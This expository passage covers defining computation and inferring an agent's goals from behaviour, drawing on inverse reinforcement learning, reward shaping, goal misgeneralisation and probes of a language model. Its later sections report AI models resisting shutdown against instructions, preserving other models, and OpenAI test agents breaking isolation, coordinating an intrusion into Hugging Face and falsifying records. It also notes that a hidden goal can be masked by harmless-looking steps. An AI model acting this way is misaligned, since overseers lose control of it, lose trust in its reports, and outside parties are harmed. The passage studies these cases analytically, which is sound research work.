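Rapaport suggests that there are algorithms as such and algorithms for particular tasks, and that questions about the two should not be confused. "Which Turing machine is this?" is about steps, while "What is it trying to accomplish?" is about a task. The many-to-many relation is a good reason to keep two senses of "computation" apart. The chess program and the war program have the same steps, so a definition by steps alone cannot distinguish them. Insertion sort and merge sort have the same goal, so they would count as the same computation if we considered only goals.

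Distinguishing two senses of "computation" does not settle every dispute. If one neuroscientist claims that the brain computes and another denies it, they may mean different things by the word. But they may both mean computation with a goal or a standard, and disagree about whether the brain has one.

Another possibility is to define a computation as a procedure paired with a specification. Rapaport says a chess program and a war simulation might have the same code but different specifications. Under this definition, they would be two computations with the same procedure. The faulty program for greatest common divisors would be wrong because its procedure did not match its specification.

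The pairs work well in engineering, where somebody has usually written a specification. They work less well for the program on the piece of paper. If its finder runs it before anybody has chosen a specification, the definition implies that the computer is not yet computing. Giving every procedure the automatic specification "do what P does" would avoid this, but P could never violate that specification, so error would again be impossible. Turner's account raises a further difficulty, because the same pair of a program and a mathematical statement could be either a program and its specification or a program and a theory about it. The definition would also have to specify which of the two has authority.

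Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, instead ties computation to an agent. He starts from the view that every physical process is a computation, which has the drawback of including gas clouds in distant galaxies. He then keeps only the processes that somebody has deliberately included to contribute to the behaviour of the agent under study. For example, when a person walks on uneven ground, the give in their muscles and joints helps the foot find a good position, so Brock counts it as computation, along with brain activity.

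On this view, the program's instructions are only part of the robot's computation, because the arm and the gripper also contribute to what the robot does. The missed block is therefore a failure within the computation rather than something that happened after it ended. Brock explicitly counts failures as part of computation because they can also affect what an agent does.

His wording leaves some doubt about which processes qualify. He describes them as deliberately included, useful to the agent, and affecting its behaviour, but a process can fit some of these descriptions and not others. Sunlight in a driver's eyes affects her behaviour but is neither useful nor deliberately included. Her ankle joints are useful, but they were not deliberately included unless natural selection counts as deliberate. A process can also contribute to behaviour without serving a goal, as a bad habit does.

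Brock wants his definition, which he calls "practical", to set aside processes that do not matter to a particular agent, and it does that reasonably well. It would be odd as a general definition, because whether a process is a computation would depend on which agent one was studying. If a computer searched for prime numbers and nobody ever used the results, its activity would not count as computing for any agent, although every step would satisfy Gurevich's axioms.

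## What behaviour can reveal about an agent's goals

A definition of computation may be able to leave out goals, but people often need to know what a person, an animal or a machine is trying to achieve, and they usually have to infer it from behaviour. Since one operation can serve several goals, behaviour is often consistent with more than one. Researchers have worked out in some detail how much ambiguity remains.

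### Two players who make the same moves

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses in exactly the same way. The first uses minimax, which works through every possible continuation and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The second looks up its move for each position in a giant table.

Suppose the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The searching program adapts to the new rules and still plays perfectly. The other program keeps using the old table, so it completes a row whenever it can and loses to almost anybody. For Shah, saying that an agent has a goal means predicting what it will do in new situations like this one. He doubts that following the table should count as the second program's goal, because such a goal would be odd and complicated.

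A reader of Shah's post suggested that somebody with a goal must have been involved in writing the table. Shah agreed, but pointed out that this goal need not be inside the program.

A player that loses the reversed game may still have a goal. A third program could search for moves that get three in a row first, whatever the rules say about who wins. It could make the same moves as the table before and after the rules are reversed. The two would behave differently on a larger board, because the table has no entries for it.

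"Win the game", "get three in a row first" and "follow the table" are *rival goal descriptions*, meaning different statements of a system's goal that predict the same observed behaviour. An observer who has seen only ordinary games has no evidence for choosing among them.

### Working backwards to a reward

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the computer looks for the policy that gets the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car, whose engineers might infer the reward from how people drive because it is hard to write down exactly how much more important a pedestrian is than a stop sign.

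Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that the main difficulty in inferring a reward function from behaviour is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns zero and none is better than another.

A small example shows how little one choice reveals. An agent at a starting point can leave by an exit, or go to a middle point and from there to an end point. Reaching the middle pays a, reaching the end pays b, and leaving by the exit pays c. Each payment is worth 0.9 times as much if it comes one step later. This factor is the *discount rate*, written γ. If the agent goes through the middle to the end, an observer who assumes that it chose well learns only that

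a + 0.9b ≥ c

Many rewards satisfy this:

| Middle (a) | End (b) | Exit (c) | What the agent seems to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | To reach the end |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | To reach the middle |
| 5 | −5 | 0 | To reach the middle, even at the cost of going on to the end |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Ng and Russell give the general condition. Let R be the list of rewards for every state, P the table of probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy, and Q the same table for some other action. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every such action, no entry in this list is negative:

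(P − Q)(I − γP)⁻¹R

Here I is the identity matrix, (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state onwards, and P − Q compares where the two actions lead. The condition is therefore one inequality, like the one above, for each alternative action in each state.

Among the rewards consistent with the agent's behaviour, Ng and Russell prefer one that makes the agent's action better than the next best by as much as possible, with a limit on the size of the rewards. They also prefer small rewards, so that most states have a reward of zero. In the example, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the first preference selects 1 for the middle, 1 for the end and −1 for the exit. If each unit of reward also carries a penalty of 0.95, the reward at the end drops to zero, because discounting makes it worth only 0.9. The simple explanation that the two preferences select may therefore be wrong,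 as it would be if the agent was in fact trying to reach the end.

### Payments that never change the best choice

Some of these rival rewards are systematically related. Programmers often give an agent extra rewards to guide its learning, a practice known as reward shaping. This can go wrong, as it did with Abel and Ho's runner, who could collect points forever. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) provides the remedy, which is to base the extra reward on the difference in value between the new state and the old one.

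Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Any numbers will do, except that states in which the task ends get 0. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. The effect on the total is easy to follow:

1. The first move, from s₀ to s₁, adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
2. The second move adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁). It comes one step later, so it is worth γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
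3. In the sum of the two, γΦ(s₁) cancels, which leaves γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).
4. The same cancellation happens at every later move, so after n moves the total addition is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).
5. If the task has ended, Φ(sₙ) is 0. If it goes on forever, γⁿ shrinks towards 0. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) is left.

The agent is in s₀ whatever it does next, so the addition changes the total for every course of action by the same amount and does not affect which policy is best.

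In the small example, suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the end and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that the potential is 10 at the middle and 0 everywhere else.

| Move | Old payment | Addition | New payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Middle to end | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Start to exit | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The longer route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the old rewards and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the new ones. The exit is still worth 0. If the start had a potential of 4, both routes would be worth 4 less, so the longer one would still be ahead by 0.9. Under the new rewards, the agent behaves exactly like one that only wants to reach the end, although someone who read those rewards as a list of its wishes would say that it loves the middle and hates the end.

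Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best. For example, suppose the agent gets the bonus of 9 for entering the middle but loses nothing when it leaves, and it can step back to the start. Going back and forth forever is then worth about 47, while going on to the end is worth 9.9. With the full addition, stepping back costs 10, so a round trip is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

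### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, did not try to pick one reward. They worked out exactly which rewards remain possible after an observer has seen unlimited evidence of a given kind. They describe the remaining rewards by the changes that the evidence cannot detect:

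- *Scaling* multiplies every payment by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* is the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- *Redistribution* moves payment between the possible results of an action without changing the average.
- *Masking* changes payments for certain moves, such as impossible ones, in any way at all.
- An *optimality-preserving* change is any that leaves the same actions best in every state. Scaling, shaping and redistribution are special cases.

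Different kinds of evidence detect different changes.

| What the observer knows | What the observer cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any optimality-preserving change |
| How often an agent that makes mistakes takes each action | Shaping and redistribution |
| How often a judge who makes mistakes prefers one whole course of events to another | Shaping with the same potential for all starting states, and changes to payments for moves that never come up |
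| The same judge's preferences between stretches of any length | Changes to payments for impossible moves |

An agent or a judge who makes mistakes is more informative than a perfect one, because the mistakes follow a pattern. In the usual model, people choose the worse of two options less often when it is much worse. With one common setting, they choose the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. A perfect judge would choose it every time in both cases, so an observer would learn which option is better but not by how much.

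Cao, Cohen and Szpruch similarly note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about the best behaviour does not identify the reward. They offer a solution for a kind of agent that deliberately keeps its choices partly random. Observing an agent in several environments can also help identify its reward. If the agent in the small example had to choose between the middle alone and the end alone, an observer could soon tell which it preferred.

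These results assume that the observer knows how the agent's mistakes arise. If every reward doubles and the agent becomes half as sensitive to differences between them, its choices stay the same. An observer who does not know the agent's sensitivity therefore cannot recover the size of the rewards. The problem is much worse if the observer does not know whether the agent is competent.

### Unknown goals and unknown competence

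Somebody who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the suspense and be spending their money sensibly, or they may want to get rich and be badly wrong about their chances. To infer what they want, an observer has to know how good they are at getting it, but has to infer both from the same purchases.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, analysed this problem by dividing a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If π is the policy, then p(R) = π. Even an observer who knows π perfectly cannot work out p and R from it, because these pairs fit any policy:

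| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Follows the policy and ignores the reward | 0 for everything |

The first agent is perfectly rational, the second is perfectly anti-rational, and the third has a fixed policy and wants nothing. More generally, any pair of a planner p and a reward R has an opposite, (−p, −R). The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The opposite of the contented lottery player is somebody who hates suspense and reliably chooses what she likes least. Watching the two players in more situations would not tell them apart, because they would make the same choices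 in all of them.

A natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation, and few people would call the anti-rational lottery player simple. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as the compression account of purpose does. They argue as follows:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short extra instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") produces the policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
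2. Given the policy, short instructions produce each pair in the table. So those three pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple.
4. A pair that matches our judgments about what people want and where they go wrong contains information that the policy does not. So it is probably more complex than the pairs in the table.

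The first three steps need a programming language that can express these instructions briefly. Somebody could invent a language in which the true pair has a very short name, but they would have to know the true pair first.

The fourth step is a conjecture, supported partly by the fact that people disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants in one study gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Even one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A full account of human mistakes would also need a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to include the size of each effect.

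The third step is enough to establish the problem without the fourth. If a reward and its opposite are equally simple, simplicity cannot show which of them a person has, however complex the true pair is.

The opposite pair gives the same policy, so it predicts the same behaviour, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help. A helper who attributed −R to the lottery player and competently pursued it would work against everything she wants. If the helper can assume nothing about her planner, any reward is possible. Whatever the helper then does, for at least one possible reward the result will fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

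People nevertheless judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about wants and competence that do not come from observation alone. One might be that somebody who swears after missing a train was trying to catch it. The result shows that an observer has to bring some such assumption to the evidence, not that goals are unknowable.

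### Predicting a competent agent

Even a fully competent agent with a known goal can be hard to predict, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how tightly an agent's past behaviour constrains predictions of what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent chooses whatever its model of the world predicts will be best, and that this model is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed.

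Their main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to get as many patients as possible to recover. Two patients in five have healthy blood pressure. For every five patients, the results are:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure (2 patients) | 1 recovers | 2 recover |
| Unhealthy blood pressure (3 patients) | 1 recovers | 1 recovers |
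| Total | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The system knows these figures and prefers B. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. This is a new condition for three patients in five, and the table does not show how those three would respond to either treatment under it. The system may believe that B would now cure all three and A none, bringing the totals to 5 for B and 1 for A. It could just as well believe that A would cure all three and B none, bringing the totals to 2 for B and 4 for A.

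The system's estimate of B's advantage over A, measured as a share of all patients, could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Both extremes are consistent with its behaviour so far, so an observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose. If it switched to A, an observer might conclude that it had stopped trying to cure people, even though its goal had not changed.

In a case like this, the smallest possible advantage of B is:

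- the share of all patients who have healthy blood pressure and recover with B,
- minus the share who have healthy blood pressure and recover with A,
- minus the share who have unhealthy blood pressure.

This gives 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If the result is above zero, the observer can rule out A. Suppose instead that four in five patients had healthy blood pressure, and that all four recovered with B but only one with A. The smallest possible advantage would then be 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4, and the system would certainly choose B. Behaviour is a better guide when the new situation was already common in the old one.

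Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. Evidence from several environments narrows the range of possible decisions. If the agent learns that something will change but nobody knows how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the agent did before.

The observer may also be unable to see the system's real goal. Suppose the medical system has its own standard of recovery, and at least 90% of the patients who recover by the hospital's standard also count as recovered by the system's. The lowest possible advantage of B then falls from −0.4, but to no lower than −0.64. If nothing connects the two standards, past behaviour gives no information about what the system will do next.

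The bounds are exact only if the system chooses the best action according to its model. Bellot and colleagues show how to loosen this assumption for a system that ignores small differences, which makes it harder to rule out a decision. They do not need to assume anything about how the system works inside, as long as some model of this kind describes its behaviour.

### Steps that many goals share

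In practice an observer sees only part of what an agent does, and often the least revealing part. A woman who saves money, learns to drive and takes an evening class in accounting may be planning to open a bakery, move abroad or look after a parent. AI researchers call saving money a *convergent* subgoal because it is useful for many different final goals.

Convergent subgoals make final goals hard to infer, partly because what they produce can serve many final goals. A woman's savings can pay for an oven or a plane ticket, so an observer learns little about which one she wants from the way she saves. The observer would learn more if she changed some of the money into Canadian dollars, because they are much less useful for buying an oven in her own town.

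Observers are also more likely to see shared steps than distinctive ones. Suppose ten people have different goals, and each takes nine steps that all of them need and one that nobody else needs. An observer who sees one step at random has a 90% chance of seeing a shared one. Preparation also usually comes first, so the distinctive step may be the last. Somebody hiding a goal could therefore act like a person with a harmless goal for most of the steps and lose very little by doing so.

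Yudkowsky argues in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* that we can't recognise an agent that wants resources for their own sake by how good it is at getting them. He compares two imaginary AI systems, one that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants to hoard resources. Both need to explore, build probes and lay rails to move titanium, and most of the work in laying a railway is the same whatever the titanium is for. The paperclip maker also has to check that none of this gets in the way of making paperclips later, but any competent planner makes checks of this kind all the time. Even if the extra checks took 5% more computation, the agent making them could still be highly competent. The two systems' behaviour would differ clearly when the paperclip maker started turning its titanium into paperclips.

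Bayes' rule gives the exact value of a piece of evidence. To compare two goals, multiply the odds before the observation by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the act under goal 1 ÷ probability of the act under goal 2)

Suppose an observer thinks a woman is equally likely to be planning to open a bakery or to move abroad. If she would save money with probability 0.9 in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing her save leaves the odds even. A hundred more acts that are equally likely under both goals wouldn't change the odds either. Then she asks about renting a shop. If she would do this with probability 0.9 when planning a bakery and 0.1 when planning to move, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the bakery. A second, independent act with the same probabilities would raise them to 81 to 1.

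The starting odds matter as well. If only one woman in a hundred who saves like this is planning a bakery and the rest are planning to move, the question about the shop raises the odds of a bakery from 1:99 to 1:11. If a woman who planned to move wanted to hide her plan, she might also ask about the shop with probability 0.9, and then the question would not change the odds.

The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 also depend on the assumption that the woman is competent. If she were anti-rational and wanted a bakery, she would avoid asking about shops, so the two probabilities would be reversed. If the observer thought competence and anti-rationality were equally likely, the act would have a probability of 0.5 under both goals and the odds would stay even. But if the observer is 95% sure she is competent, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.14, and the odds rise to about 6 to 1. A fairly mild normative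 assumption is therefore enough to recover much of the evidence.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

An observer does not always need to know which rival goal description is true. If two reward functions make the same action best in every choice that matters, acting on the wrong one does no harm. For example, a robot programmed with rewards of 9 and −9 would take the same route as one programmed with 0 and 1.

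Skalse and colleagues turn this reply into a test. Let f(R) be the evidence that a reward R would produce, and g(R) the result that somebody wants to calculate from it, such as the best policy. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if, for any two rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In a fixed environment, most of the kinds of evidence studied pass this test when the aim is to find a best policy. An important exception is a perfect judge's ranking of outcomes, with no other information. If the judge ranks a beach holiday above a city break and a city break above staying at home, we cannot tell whether the judge would give up a guaranteed city break for a 50/50 chance of the beach holiday or staying at home.

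The test's result can change when the environment changes. Suppose a courier's shortcut is equally likely to lead to the north gate or the south gate. One reward is worth 1 at either gate, and another is worth 4 at the north gate and −2 at the south. Both average 1, so a courier with either reward takes the shortcut rather than stay put for 0. If the shortcut is then changed so that it always leads to the south gate, a courier with the first reward still takes it, but a courier with the second stays put.

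Skalse and colleagues prove that if redistribution leaves the evidence unchanged, the evidence is compatible with any average payment for an action whose possible results have changed. The proof requires payments that depend on where an action leads. If the payment depended only on the courier's position and action, nobody could redistribute it between the gates.

Potential shaping is safer, since it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment with the same discount rate. At a different rate, the best policy can differ between the old and new rewards. Suppose the exit in the small example gives a reward of 0.7. At a rate of 0.9, the route to the end is worth 0.9 under both the old and the new rewards, so the agent takes it either way. At a rate of 0.5, the route is worth 0.5 under the old rewards, so the agent leaves by the exit. Under the new rewards of 9 and −9, it is worth 4.5,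 so the agent carries on to the middle.

Whether a rival description of an agent's goal is harmless depends on which situations the agent will face. An agent that wants to reach the middle of a road and one that wants to reach its end both set out the same way. While the whole road is open, either can carry a parcel to the middle. If the road closes beyond the middle, the first agent will still set out, but the second will have no reason to.

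## Testing which goal an AI system has

Closing the road beyond its middle would show whether an agent wanted to reach the middle or the end. Researchers test trained AI systems in a similar way. They put the system in a situation where rival descriptions of its goal predict different actions, and see what it does.

### Moving the coin

An early test of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent received a reward only for collecting the coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The goals "get the coin" and "go right" would therefore have led to the same behaviour throughout training.

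The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether its goal is to get the coin, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

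Varying the coin's position during training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues had some evidence against the possibility that the original agent had the coin as its goal but failed to recognise it in the middle of a level. They trained the agent using two linked components, an *actor* that chooses the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it, even at the end.

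"Go to the end wall" also fitted the agent's behaviour, so the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. This is evidence against the wall being its goal, but "get as far as possible from the start" still fits, because the agent always started on the left. Starting it near the right-hand end would help distinguish that goal from "go right", but researchers can only use such tests to compare goals that somebody has thought of.

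Another possible explanation is that the agent has no goal and only follows fixed responses, like Shah's noughts-and-crosses player with its table of moves. Langosco and colleagues tested a way to measure this on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated how probable a path would be for an agent heading for a particular square, averaged over all possible target squares, and how probable it would be under a fixed rule, averaged over many possible rules. If the two kinds of explanation are assumed to be equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule turns these numbers into the probability that the path came from an agent with a goal.

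| Path | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random until it meets a memorised route | 0.07 |

The measure gives sensible results here, though the researchers built the paths to represent each type. It also requires a list of possible goals in advance, and soon becomes impractical to calculate in larger environments.

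### Rewording an instruction

An experimenter can change a language model's situation by changing its instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported an experiment in which models working on a simple task learned that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some of the models prevented the shutdown and kept working, even though their instructions told them to allow it.

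A model might resist shutdown because its goal is to preserve itself. Its only goal might instead be to finish the task, which it cannot do if the machine is off. Or it might be trying to follow two conflicting instructions when it is unclear which takes priority.

*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* describes Palisade's tests of increasingly strong instructions to allow a shutdown. One version asked the model to "please" allow it, the next said that the model "MUST" do so, and another added that this took priority over every other instruction. Clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not always end it in OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

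Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. The team concluded from the model's written reasoning that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it saw as its main goal. When the team stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

The rival explanations predict the following behaviour:

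| What drives the model | Unfinished task, unclear priority | Unfinished task, shutdown comes first | Finished task, no clear order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at any cost | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Survival, unless a clear order forbids it | Resists | Complies | Resists |
| Finishing the task, unless a clear order forbids it | Resists | Complies | Complies |
| Following instructions only | May resist | Complies | Complies |

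Gemini's response to the new wording is strong evidence against the top row. It does not distinguish between the other three, which all predict that a model will comply with a clear order. A shutdown after the task is finished would better test whether the model has survival as a goal. Even so, researchers on both sides came to agree that something like a drive to finish the task explains much of the behaviour.

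*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's later and larger study, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models differed substantially in how often they resisted shutdown. They were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the text that a developer puts before a conversation. Developers usually intend that text to have more authority, so this result is surprising if the models resisted only because they didn't know which instruction mattered more. One possible explanation is that they pay most attention to instructions that come with the task.

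A newer University of California study, reported by Fortune (2026), raises the same problem with a different motive. Models in the study acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity with other AI systems. The models may also be copying the way people protect one another in their training texts. Replacing the threatened model with a person would help separate solidarity from the other two explanations, since solidarity with AI gives a model no reason to protect a person.

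### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators cannot always put a system in a new situation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but OpenAI had already deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so the investigators could not rerun it and had to work from records.

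The agents were taking a computer-security test with an automatic scorer. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The most persuasive evidence is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, but held back because they believed the scorer would also check *how* each agent had got its answer. Stealing answers would not have solved that problem, but learning how the scorer worked might have.

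OpenAI had not set up such a check. An observer who knew the real scoring rules, but not what the agents believed, would have struggled to explain the attack as an attempt to pass the test. METR knew about the belief because it had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

The goal of learning about the scorer explains the group's project better than it explains why each agent joined. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. According to METR, they joined because they thought the research would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments for the group, which an agent that only wanted to pass would avoid. But the organisers often recruited agents that were near the end of their budget or already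 expected the scorer to reject them, so these agents had little to lose.

The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration, which could explain this, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

METR says it is less confident in its judgement about this incident than about simpler ones. It estimates that its records cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on their main message board. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, though METR found only small tests of this.

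A bigger problem for judging motives is that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. These AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading, which made them likely to report whatever motive that agent gave. This problem has less effect on the evidence that the attacking agents already had the answers, because that evidence depends on what they could do as well as on what they wrote.

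### A map inside a language model

Researchers can also look for beliefs and plans inside a system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids with 7 to 15 squares on each side, some of which had walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square.

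They first tested its behaviour. It chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. An agent that had only learned to go right, like the one in CoinRun, would have failed this test.

The result was less clear when the grid also contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it picked up the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

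They used *probes*, small programs that learn to predict something from the numbers inside a network. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid. It was right about 70% of the time, rising to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. The model therefore seemed to have a rough map of the grid.

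The decoded map helped distinguish wrong moves caused by a mistaken belief from those caused by not pursuing the goal. A driver with an outdated map may turn into a closed road while trying to reach the right house. Similarly, on average 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been correct.

That suggests many of the errors came from faulty beliefs, but some matches may be luck. In an open grid, two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of fitting a wrong map. The true grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded map did, at about 87% compared with 82.5%.

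Another probe tried to read the model's next ten moves all at once.

| | Before written reasoning | After written reasoning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | 75% | 60% | – |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |

As the model reasoned, probes decoded its next move more accurately and its map less accurately. The best probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This is evidence of some planning, but not of a detailed plan.

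It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found. The researchers changed the model's internal numbers in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes read the map, and its choice of move stayed the same. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and at other points in the text. Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. The evidence for the Clock and Pizza procedures was stronger in this respect, because removing circles changed the networks' answers in the predicted ways.

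The map shows what the model believes, and an observer can combine that with the model's moves to infer its goal. Even a perfect map would not reveal the goal by itself, because a system whose goal was to *avoid* the goal square would also need to represent the square's location.

### Many explanations of one small network

One might hope that a complete search of a network would leave only one explanation of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two directions:

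- They looked for circuits that computed XOR with the rest of the network removed, and then for logic gates that matched the neurons in each circuit.
- They started with an algorithm made of logic gates, and looked for neurons that responded to changes in the way its steps would.

The first search found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second search tested two algorithms. Both fitted the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to its neurons. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

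The researchers did not count interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1, so this is not the labelling ambiguity of the door gate. Larger networks had even more explanations:

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Median from the first search | Median from the second search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the second. Networks had fewer interpretations when they had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few small layers alone.

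These totals depend on how different two circuits must be to count as separate explanations. Counting circuits that differ by only one connection as the same explanation gives a much smaller number. A circuit that works after everything else has been removed may also be a backup that contributes little when the whole network is running. But these two factors do not explain all of the multiplicity, because the second search tested the neurons inside the complete network and still found two algorithms with different steps.

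Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but the current tests are too weak to identify one true explanation. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation. They suggest stricter tests, which would have to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. They also consider the possibility that there is no unique answer, as with two formulations of classical mechanics that use different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

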